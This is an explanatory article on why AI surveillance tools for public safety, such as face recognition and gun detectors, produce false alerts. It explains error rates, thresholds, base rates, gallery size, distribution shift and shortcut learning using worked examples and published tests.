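# Why AI surveillance software used for public safety makes mistakes, and what large technology companies have not fixed

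## What the software does and how its errors are counted

AI surveillance software for public safety analyses camera images or sound and alerts a person when it detects something resembling what its users are looking for, such as a wanted face, a gun, a fight or a gunshot. Police forces, schools and transport operators use it because they have far more footage than their staff can watch. Nearly all of it uses machine learning. Developers collect labelled examples, called training data, and adjust a program until its output agrees with the labels, rather than writing rules for what a rifle looks like. A program trained this way to sort inputs, such as video frames, into categories is called a classifier. It outputs a score, which will sometimes be misleading.

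On 9 December 2025 a camera system at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, raised an alert for a man in camouflage with a rifle at his shoulder. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). In the band room the officer found a student with a clarinet, wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day. The police report, which the local station News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County...* (2025), adds that he was wearing a tactical vest. Trained employees at ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, review each alert before it goes out, and they passed this one. "We don't think we made an error," its co-founder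 Sam Alaimo told the Post, arguing that it was better to send police than not.

Alaimo was judging the decision to send police, given that picture. Whether the alert counts as a software error depends only on whether there was a gun. There was none, so the alert was a false positive, like the one a bag of crisps had set off in Baltimore County, Maryland, two months earlier. When the software misses a real gun, the error is a false negative.

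### The kinds of software

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, distinguishes three police uses of face recognition. In one, retrospective face recognition, officers search a gallery of stored photographs for the face of an unknown person after an event. The image they submit, called the probe image, is a still from CCTV, a phone or social media. British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its software.

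In live face recognition, cameras film passers-by in the street and software compares each face with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are seeking. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales had it by March 2026, and police cameras there scanned 4.6 million faces during 2024. In the third use, which POST calls operator-initiated, an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone who cannot or will not give a name and check the picture on the spot.

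Weapon detectors search camera feeds for guns without identifying people. Behaviour detectors use much the same technique to recognise postures and movements, such as a fall, a fight or a person climbing down onto a railway track. Gunshot detectors use microphones spread over a neighbourhood. A classifier distinguishes shots from fireworks and backfiring engines, and the system locates the sound from small differences in when it reaches several microphones.

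### One face search, step by step

*Rekognition face matching*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the steps its paid service uses to compare faces. Other products follow broadly the same order.

The software begins by finding the face. According to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, one of Rekognition's search functions uses the largest face in a picture, so a user interested in someone at the back has to crop the picture first. A mistake at this stage can make the later steps unreliable. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), describes a test of the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The testers went back to 28 probe images that had given odd results and used a manual tool for marking the eyes. In some images the software had found no eyes, and in others a small face in the background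 had caused a false match.

Next the software cuts out the head and turns it upright, and a neural network converts the crop into a face vector, which is a list of numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers train the network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its parameters, which typically number in the tens of millions, so that two pictures of one person score as more alike and pictures of two people as less alike. The trained network can also describe the faces of people who were in none of the training pictures. In Rekognition, the gallery is a store of these vectors.

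The software then compares the probe's vector with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score, from 0 to 100 in Rekognition's case. The score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that they show the same person. Poor light, a turned head or a blurred lens can lower the score for two pictures of one person, and matching sunglasses can raise it for pictures of two strangers.

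Finally, the software applies a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. It returns the gallery images that exceed the threshold, best first, up to the number the user has set. Some police searches have no threshold, so the software returns the nearest candidates however poor the likeness. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". Amazon worked with the police of Washington County, Oregon, on a system without a threshold, according to *About-Face*, published by POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

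A person then checks the software's results. On the Police National Database, a trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who must treat it as intelligence and look for other evidence. In live use, the software returns only one candidate, and the officers near the camera decide what to do.

### How a weapon detector differs

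A weapon detector examines each frame of video, marks regions that might contain an object, and scores each region for the categories in its training data, rather than comparing it with a gallery of stored images. The training data includes many pictures of people holding guns. An image of someone holding a clarinet at the shoulder can score highly as a gun because the long dark shape, raised elbows and tilted head are similar to those in the pictures.

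Vendors handle high scores differently. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the process at Omnilert, a Virginia company whose detector runs on a school's existing cameras. Alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, who can forward them to school security with an enlarged image of the suspected weapon. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

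Errors are harder to count in gun detection than in face recognition because they can be counted by frame or by event. If a camera delivers ten frames a second and a gun stays in view for ten seconds, a detector that registers the gun in a single frame has missed 99 frames out of 100 but still caught the event. If the same detector misreads one harmless frame in 100,000, that camera will produce a false detection about every three hours. A vendor can therefore accurately describe this performance with a very good number or a very bad one, depending on the unit it chooses.

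### Two error rates and a threshold

Testers measure the accuracy of face searches with two rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone anyway. Testers must know beforehand who is in the gallery to measure either rate, so both come mostly from tests with volunteers.

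Changing the threshold affects both error rates. In the invented example below, a police force runs 1,000 searches. The person is in the gallery in 100 of these searches and absent in the other 900. For simplicity, we assume that a search for someone in the gallery returns either the right person or nobody.

| Threshold | Right person returned (of 100) | TPIR | Someone wrongly returned (of 900) | FPIR | Correct outcomes (of 1,000) |
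|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98 | 98% | 180 | 20% | 818 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 90% | 18 | 2% | 972 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0% | 960 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 removes all 180 false matches but makes the software miss 38 more people the force wanted to find. The last column shows what an advertisement would call accuracy, which is 81.8, 97.2 and 96.0 per cent at the three thresholds. A program that never returned a match would score 90 per cent, higher than the software at its lowest threshold. This accuracy figure also depends on the base rate, which is the share of people searched for who are in the gallery. If 500 of the 1,000 were in the gallery, the same software would score 89, 94 and 80 per cent at the same thresholds, and the strictest setting would fall from second place to last.

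Cognitec's software shows the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory ran about 3,500 searches for people in a gallery of some 180,000 pictures and about 3,900 for people who were not in it, using mostly good photographs. At a threshold of 0.90, the TPIR was 91.9 per cent and there were no false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the TPIR to 99.0 per cent and the false positive rate to 2.7 per cent. At 0.70, they were 99.8 and 32.6 per cent. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A vendor could advertise this as 99.9 per cent accuracy, but without a threshold every search for someone who is not in the gallery also returns somebody.

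Setting the threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes to accept. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, which also rejects any single accuracy figure, reports that the force chose 55 on its product's scale. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised against going higher because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. The force could lower the threshold to 51, but Taylor thought a 1.7 per cent gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23 per cent rise in the proportion of false alarms. Measurements can't determine how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each arrest. Another force can't simply copy the number either, because each algorithm has its own scale, so 0.80 in one product and 80 in another are unrelated settings.

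Larger galleries also produce more false positives. When the person being searched for is not in the gallery, every comparison is with a stranger. If each comparison has a small probability *p* of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons are roughly independent, then a search of *N* images produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is close to *N* × *p* when that product is small, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses this scaling. At threshold 55, it puts the false positive rate at about 1 in 5,700 passers-by for a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 89 per cent in both cases.

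Figures from street operations often use yet another denominator. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, and POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 per cent. Ten out of 2,077 is about 0.5 per cent, so POST's figure makes sense only as a share of all the faces scanned, which would be roughly three million. That figure is a passer-by's risk of setting off a false alert, while the 0.5 per cent is the chance that an alert an officer has just received is false. Neither figure counts wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because nobody knows how many there were.

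### Who makes it

Most of the products that police and schools use come from companies little known outside the trade. Cognitec supplies the search software for the Police National Database. The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for its new Strategic Facial Matching service, according to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), which tested the algorithm. Corsight makes live face recognition software. Clearview, which claims to hold more than 70 billion face images from the internet, is among the suppliers that American law enforcement uses most. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell weapon detection software. NEC is harder to classify because it has a large police business, but the Federation of American Scientists lists it among the big technology companies, with Amazon, Microsoft, Toshiba and Apple. The NPL tested NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

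Amazon, unusually, sells Rekognition as a general service and lets the customer build the gallery and set the threshold. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at its default threshold of 80, the software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 for police work. AWS still describes 80 as acceptable for uses such as personal photo collections. Since June 2020, Amazon has barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. After a government disclosure about the FBI, a company spokesperson stressed to Computer Weekly that the ban does not cover the service's other features.

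Microsoft has also developed and marketed face recognition. Google has trained face models on pictures that its users uploaded and labelled, and IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020. So a claim that "technology giants" have failed to fix surveillance errors needs to name a product. A false match on the Police National Database is evidence about Cognitec's software and the people who configured it, not about Google's software. Likewise, a better model in a large company's laboratory does not help a person flagged by another firm's older program.

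Even knowing the vendor may not be enough to judge a system's accuracy, because accuracy can change between versions. The Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told the site that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, and that the company had completely replaced the component that finds faces.

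## Why a classifier that passes its tests can fail in use

A product's accuracy can also change while its software stays the same. Developers measure a classifier's error on labelled examples that they kept out of its training. The result predicts the error in a school or a station only if those examples resemble what the cameras there record. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual assumption as p_tr(x, y) = p_te(x, y), where x is an input, such as a video frame, and y is its correct label, such as "gun" or "no gun". The equation means that each combination of input and label is equally likely in training and in testing. If a developer shuffles one collection of footage and splits it into training and test parts, the assumption holds automatically. It usually stops holding once a customer installs the software, and researchers call this change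 distribution shift.

### When the footage differs from the test

Take a detector that misjudges 1 per cent of daytime frames and 20 per cent of night-time frames. Its developer tests it on a collection in which 95 per cent of the frames come from daytime. A rail depot then installs it on cameras where 60 per cent of the footage comes from the night. The overall error rates are:

- in the test: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%
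- at the depot: 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.4%

The depot gets more than six times the advertised error rate from an unchanged model, although the developer measured correctly.

If the developer had published the day and night error rates separately, the depot could have estimated its own error rate before buying. The estimate would have been rough, because a test of 1,000 frames with this mix contains only 50 from the night. Ten errors in 50 are compatible with a true night-time error rate between about 11 and 33 per cent, which would put the depot's overall rate between about 7 and 20 per cent.

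Darkness is only one way footage can change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main kinds of shift by the part of p(x, y) that changes, where p(x, y) is the probability of input x occurring with label y. This probability equals p(x) × p(y|x), the frequency of an input times the probability of a label given that input. It also equals p(y) × p(x|y), the frequency of a label times the probability of an input given that label.

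In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. At the depot, for example, dark frames become more common, but the correct label for a picture of a trespasser doesn't change. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and customers who use a system outside the conditions it was built for.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a developer might test a gun detector on photographs half of which show guns, then sell it to a school where almost no camera images do. If images with and without guns each look the same as they did in the test, the detector will miss the same share of guns and flag the same share of harmless images. The share of its alerts that are correct can still fall sharply, as the calculation for rare events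 below shows.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the correct label for a given input changes. For example, when a court withdraws a warrant, a face match that would have been a correct alert the day before leads to a wrongful stop unless somebody updates the police watchlist. More footage would not help, because the images have not changed.

Real installations tend to combine these shifts. Moving a camera from a school corridor to a rail yard changes the light, how often incidents occur and the rules about who may be there. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats this joint shift as the most general and most difficult case.

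The effect is easy to reproduce with current tools. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to recognise scenes in aerial photographs. They tested each network on held-out photographs from the same collection, then on two collections compiled by other researchers, using only the categories that the collections shared. Accuracy fell from 97–99 per cent to 84–93 per cent. In the worst case, the error rate rose from 1.8 to 15.6 per cent.

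The ordinary test ranked the three networks in the right order but understated how much they differed. In that comparison, they scored within 0.7 percentage points of one another on the familiar pictures, but the best and worst were seven points apart on the unfamiliar ones. The collections differ in several ways, so nobody can attribute the fall in scores to a single cause. Aerial scenes also differ from CCTV footage, though mounting cameras on drones is increasingly common.

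### Where the training data has gaps

A developer who knows how the mix will change can allow for it with importance weighting. This multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by w = p_te / p_tr, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. If the depot's detector had trained on the same 95-to-5 mix of day and night frames as its test, each night frame would count 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 times and each day frame 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 times. The weighted average error on the training data would then estimate the error at the depot, and training could reduce it.

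The drawback of this correction is that 5 per cent of the frames now carry 60 per cent of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the number of examples by the average of w², 10,000 frames weighted this way are equivalent to only about 1,400 unweighted ones. If the night frames are unusual, their peculiarities count twelve times as much in training.

Reweighting fails when the training data contains no night frames. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) gives the condition as P_test(x) > 0 ⟹ P_train(x) > 0, meaning any input that can occur in use must also have been possible in training. Without night frames, the weight becomes 0.60 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no night examples to apply it to.

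Fang and colleagues proved that the developer's figure is then always too favourable for the loss functions that developers normally use. The classifier's true expected loss in use, R, is a sum over everything the cameras might record, so it can be split into a part that the training data covers and a part that it does not. The weighted training loss, J, equals the covered part. The uncovered part is greater than zero for these loss functions, so J < R for every possible classifier. J excludes the night-time errors, so training has no means of reducing them.

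A classifier can still work well in use even if its test figure is too favourable. Fang and colleagues illustrated this with red and blue points on a two-by-two grid, where the training data came only from the two squares on the left. The boundary that a weighted model learned on the left also worked on the right with one arrangement of the colours, but failed completely with another. The developer could not have known from the left-hand squares which to expect. Fang and colleagues' own method needs at least a few labelled examples from the missing region, so somebody still has to collect them.

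For public safety software, some of those examples are hard to get. Hodge and colleagues observe that some data is too dangerous or expensive to collect, and that some events happen too rarely. There is little footage of armed attackers in school corridors, so a developer who needs thousands of examples will probably have to stage or generate most of them. Staged scenes differ from real attacks in their lighting, clothes and gestures.

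Hodge and colleagues also distinguish gaps in the training data from uses the designers never intended. In their example, a car built for European roads is not designed to read Chinese road signs. It should recognise a rare European sign, but the training data may include too few pictures of that sign for the model to learn it. A clarinet in a school corridor is like the rare European sign, because a gun detector sold to schools has to cope with whatever pupils carry.

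### How models learn shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a large training collection with no obvious gaps. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual tests but fails under different conditions. The paper's best-known example is a network that recognised cows well on grass but failed when they appeared elsewhere. Most of the cows in its training pictures were in fields, so grass was a good predictor of the label "cow".

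One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the model could make reasonably good predictions without relying much on the lungs.

Geirhos and colleagues showed why testing did not catch this in a small demonstration, in which they trained a network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used position, although a person would use shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random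 guessing once the objects moved. A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same coincidences, so a classifier that relies on them will still pass.

The same could happen with guns. If 950 of 1,000 training pictures of people with guns show raised elbows, and 50 of 1,000 pictures of people without guns do, a rule that checks only for raised elbows is right 95 per cent of the time, both in training and in any test from the same collection. At a band rehearsal, the same rule would wrongly flag everyone holding an instrument to the shoulder. The false alert in Oviedo fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the clarinet's resemblance to a gun barrel could also have caused the alert.

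Ten times as many pictures would not help either if they came with the same proportion of raised elbows. The developer would need pictures in which pose and weapon vary independently, and someone would have to suspect that the classifier was relying on elbows before commissioning them. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that enlarging datasets by orders of magnitude had not made shortcuts disappear, and that some of the patterns networks exploit are almost invisible to people. Image models have grown much larger since then, and experiments are needed to determine how far scale has removed particular shortcuts.

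### Unfamiliar objects and confident answers

Developers have traditionally trained classifiers under what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that all future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Many classifiers build this assumption into their last step. They compute a raw score *z* for each category on a fixed list, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100 with a formula called softmax. Each category *k* receives a share equal to e^*z*_k divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the categories.

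A classifier whose only categories are "rifle", "umbrella" and "broom" has no correct answer for a clarinet. It might give the clarinet raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 97.6, 1.8 and 0.7 per cent. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4 would give the same percentages, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. The 97.6 per cent therefore means that the clarinet resembles a rifle much more than it resembles an umbrella or a broom, though it may not resemble a rifle very closely.

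Adding a "none of these" category helps with the harmless objects that the developer thought to photograph. It is unreliable for other objects because, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, the unknowns that matter in use are the ones left out of training. Some detectors avoid the forced choice by scoring each category separately, so all the scores can be low, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high score.

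For example, suppose a model measures a single visual feature, *x*. Harmless objects in its training data score around 0 and guns around 2, and it computes the probability of a gun as 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*x* − 1))). A typical harmless object gets 1.8 per cent and a typical gun 98.2 per cent. An object with *x* = 3, further out than anything in training, gets 99.97 per cent, which is higher than the real guns in the training data. The model's confidence depends on distance from the boundary between the categories, and an input can be far from that boundary because it is unlike anything in the training data.

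A face recognition search with a threshold has the advantage that it can return nobody, but the software is still vulnerable to unfamiliar images. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on NIST's work, describes a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, blur and resolution within which the software can be expected to work. In one example from outside this envelope, a comparison involving a face of only 32 by 24 pixels gives a high score to the wrong person. A picture that small contains little that distinguishes one person from another, but the network still converts it into a vector and the software still computes a similarity.

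Better models can recognize faces in a wider range of photographs. Grother used algorithms from about 2023 to search for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people's pictures. They ranked his portrait first, with a high score, even when he searched with photographs in which his face was turned as far as 60 degrees from the camera. In the 2026 version of the exercise, a full profile also worked. These results illustrate progress but don't measure it, because the photographs he searched with were all of one man. He lists very poor images, long gaps in time, children and injuries among the causes of the remaining errors.

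Ideally, the software would detect an unfamiliar image and not classify it. Almansour and Tonguz tested six methods that score single images for unfamiliarity. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the methods ranked the pair correctly between 71 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Methods that compared batches of 16 to 64 images with the training data were generally more reliable. These can warn an operator that a camera's footage has changed, but not that a particular alert may be wrong.

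### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Even without unfamiliar objects or shortcuts, a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of inputs that show the real thing. Let *t* be the share of real cases that trigger an alert and *q* the share of harmless inputs that do. Out of *M* inputs, *bM* are real and produce *tbM* true alerts, and the other (1 − *b*)*M* are harmless and produce *q*(1 − *b*)*M* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule:

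share of alerts that are true = *tb* / (*tb* + *q*(1 − *b*))

A gun detector might catch 99 per cent of guns and misread 1 per cent of harmless pictures. If half the pictures in a test set show guns, 99 per cent of its alerts are right. If only one picture in 10,000 shows a gun, just under 1 per cent of its alerts are right, even though its error rates are the same. This is the label shift described earlier. For rare events, the share of alerts that are right depends mostly on how the false-positive rate *q* compares with the base rate *b*. When the two are equal, at most about half of the alerts are right.

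Video makes *b* extremely small. A school district with 7,000 cameras, each supplying one frame a second for eight hours a day, would produce 7,000 × 28,800, or 201.6 million, frames daily. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a gun in only one frame per 100 million, a thousand times better than the previous section's example rate of one in 100,000. The district still gets about two false alarms a day, or 363 over a 180-day school year. If a real gun comes into view once that year and the detector catches it, one alert in 364 is true, or about 0.3 per cent. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only one false alarm a year, or one per 36 billion frames.

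False detections average two a day whether or not the errors are independent, but the number of separate incidents depends on whether they are. An umbrella that triggers the detector will probably trigger it again a second later. If false detections come in runs of ten frames and the software groups each run into one alert, staff see a false alarm every five days instead of two a day, and about 1 alert in 37 is true. False detections may also come mostly from a few cameras, such as the one outside the band room. A buyer therefore needs to know what kind of site a vendor's rate comes from.

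A detector with these figures can still be useful. It has reduced 36 billion frames to 364 alerts, and if a trained person can dismiss the 363 false ones in a few seconds each, the district may decide the detector is worth having. The case for it is much weaker if many of the false alerts end in a lockdown.

When the base rate is higher, a smaller share of alerts is false. In the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25, about one face in 1,450 set off a correct alert, which helps to explain why so few of the alerts were false. Armed intruders are far rarer in any school than people on a police watchlist are on London's streets, so an equally good weapon detector would produce a far larger share of false alerts.

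### What a large gallery does to a face search

Searching a gallery also gives rare errors many chances to happen. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate, the probability that pictures of two different people score above the threshold.

The table applies the formula to four galleries of realistic size, with an *f* of 1 in 10 million. One gallery has 49 million photographs, the number that *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports for the search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan.

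| Gallery | Images | Average false matches per search | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec | 180,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Police National Database | 19 million | 1.9 | 85% |
| Search in the Williams case | 49 million | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| Clearview's claimed collection | 70 billion | 7,000 | practically all |

Only the gallery sizes are real and the other inputs are assumed, so the 85 per cent is not a measurement of the Police National Database. The assumed false match rate is of a plausible order of magnitude, because the National Physical Laboratory's false positive rate of 2.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 corresponds to an *f* of about 1.5 in 10 million.

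Finding no false positives in a small gallery proves little about how often they would occur in a much larger one. At 0.90, the laboratory found none in about 3,900 searches of a gallery of 180,000 images. That result is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.08 per cent. If errors grew with the gallery as the formula predicts, that rate would rise to about 8 per cent with 19 million images.

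The real numbers differ from these because the calculation assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match and that every comparison is independent. NIST's fuller version uses a separate false match rate for each pair of demographic groups, because people of the same sex and similar age and origin are mistakenly matched more often. The number of people in the gallery who resemble the probe therefore matters more than the gallery's total size. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

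Relatives also violate the independence assumption. In searches of 12 million mugshots, some matches counted as wrong still get high scores. Grother attributes these scores to twins and siblings, and to records that list one person under two identities, in which case the software has matched the person correctly and the error is in the records.

Differences between probe images can matter even more. Suppose half of all probes never match a stranger, while the other half, perhaps the blurred ones, match strangers at a rate of 2 in 10 million. The average is still 1 in 10 million, but when 19 million images are searched, 49 per cent of searches return a wrong person, instead of the 85 per cent expected if every probe had the average rate. All the errors come from the worse half, where 98 per cent of searches return a wrong person. The average error rate would then overstate the risk for a clear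 photograph and understate it for a poor one.

The wrong matches also become more convincing as the gallery grows. Argueta and colleagues selected eight men from a collection of American booking photographs and, for each, found the most similar picture of somebody else in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the average similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41. The evidence for each step is thin because there were only eight men, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the collection than the other two. Earlier research that they review found the same trend, including a study of galleries from 1,000 to 64,000 people in which the rate of correct first-place results fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the gallery's size.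 Adding strangers to the gallery raises the best score among them without lowering the right person's score.

According to NIST, most search algorithms make *N* separate comparisons and so follow the formula, but a significant minority do not. Some of that minority adjust the highest scores that strangers receive so that the false positive rate stays constant as the gallery grows. A customer can't tell from the formula which kind of product it has bought, so it has to test the product on a gallery of the size it will use.

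In live face recognition, doubling the length of the watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts. If the people added are as likely to walk past the camera as those already listed, it doubles the true alerts too, and the share of alerts that are true stays the same. That share falls when the police add people who are unlikely to be in the area.

### What changing the threshold can and cannot do

Without an automatic adjustment, the owner of a system has to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. To keep false positives at 1.8 per cent while going from 180,000 images to 19 million, *f* must fall from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in a billion. The higher threshold also excludes some correct matches. In 2010 NIST reported that, for a population of 1.6 million, reducing false candidates from one in every two searches to one in every ten cut the share of people correctly found from 89 to 85 per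 cent. The best algorithm at the first setting was not the best at the second. Today's software performs far better at both settings.

Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. If a stranger in the gallery scores higher than the person the police want, every threshold that admits the right person also admits the stranger. Changing the threshold also doesn't change how rare guns are in schools. A stricter setting reduces *q*, which raises the share of alerts that are true, but it usually lowers *t* too, and at some point the detector misses the event the school bought it to detect.

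A threshold can also fail when conditions differ from those in which it was chosen. Pangelinan and colleagues tested this using booking photographs of Black men and galleries of 2,500 to nearly 13,000 people. They set a threshold on good photographs and then blurred the probe images or reduced their resolution, in the worst case to 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes. As quality fell, the share of enrolled people whom the software recognised as enrolled dropped below 2 per cent. The software still rejected nearly everyone who was not in the gallery, so a user who checked only for false positives would not have noticed the failure.

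They also calculated the best result any threshold could have given, using the correct answers to choose a new one for every combination of gallery and image quality. No police force could do this, because it would need to know beforehand who was in the gallery. Even with these thresholds, when the worst images of enrolled people passed, the top candidate was the right person only 66 to 84 per cent of the time. The matching software was a research model called AdaFace, so the percentages do not apply to Cognitec's or Corsight's products.

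In that experiment, poor images produced misses, whereas Grother's 32-by-24-pixel example produced a false match. Either error can occur, depending on the algorithm and on what is wrong with the image. A police force that chooses its threshold using clear custody photographs therefore can't predict whether its CCTV stills will produce more false matches or more misses, and has to measure both on the kind of stills it searches.

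## Experiments on making classifiers robust

In controlled experiments, researchers take a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs, change the photographs without changing what they show, and measure how much accuracy it loses. A classifier that loses little is called robust.

### Benchmarks that change the pictures

The standard test of image classifiers in the 2010s was ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet's test pictures damaged with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They scored networks on an error index set to 100 for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate on clean pictures, scored 76.7. Most of that improvement came from its higher accuracy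 in general, and it lost about as much accuracy on the damaged pictures as AlexNet did.

ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in the same year, changed the scene instead of the image quality. They paid people to photograph household objects at home in odd positions, in unlikely rooms and from unusual angles. These pictures posed a problem similar to that of the clarinet in Oviedo. The collection has 50,000 pictures, and 113 of its 313 categories also occur in ImageNet. On those categories, leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

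WILDS, a set of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tests models on changes in data that occur in real applications. One dataset comes from fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A model trained on pictures from 243 cameras had an F1 score of 47 on new pictures from the same cameras and 31 on pictures from 48 other cameras. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of detections that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of real cases found, as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The species and the task were the same, so the loss came from moving to new locations. The same kind of change occurs when a vendor installs a detector at a new customer's site.

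By then there were many specialised training methods for this problem, which is known as domain generalisation. Typically, the developer trains a model on data from several sources and penalises it for using features that differ between them, in the hope that the remaining features will also work on data from a new source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on a testbed called DomainBed, using the same networks, seven data collections and amount of tuning for each. None improved accuracy by more than one percentage point over ordinary training, which minimises the average error.

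ImageNet-C has since become a weaker test because newer models train on huge collections of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, noisy or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C scored very differently on these. Nineteen people also viewed the pictures in a darkened laboratory, for 2.5 seconds each, and the best models matched or beat the best people. People had beaten the models in earlier experiments, so it is no longer true in general that damaged pictures confuse software more than they confuse people. But CCTV cameras don't produce distortions like these, so the result doesn't show how well a model would perform on real night-time footage.

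### More varied data, altered copies and synthetic images

The easiest remedy is augmentation. During training, the developer adds cropped, darkened, blurred or otherwise altered copies of each picture under the original label. A model that relies on details the alterations destroy will misclassify many of the copies, so training pushes it towards features that survive. The gain can be large. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues combined two augmentation methods and reduced ResNet-50's error index on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 53.6.

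Augmentation helps mainly with changes like the ones the developer simulated. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that training on augmented pictures can overfit to particular types of damage. A detector trained on artificially darkened daytime pictures may therefore fail on real night footage, which also has grain, headlight glare and often no colour.

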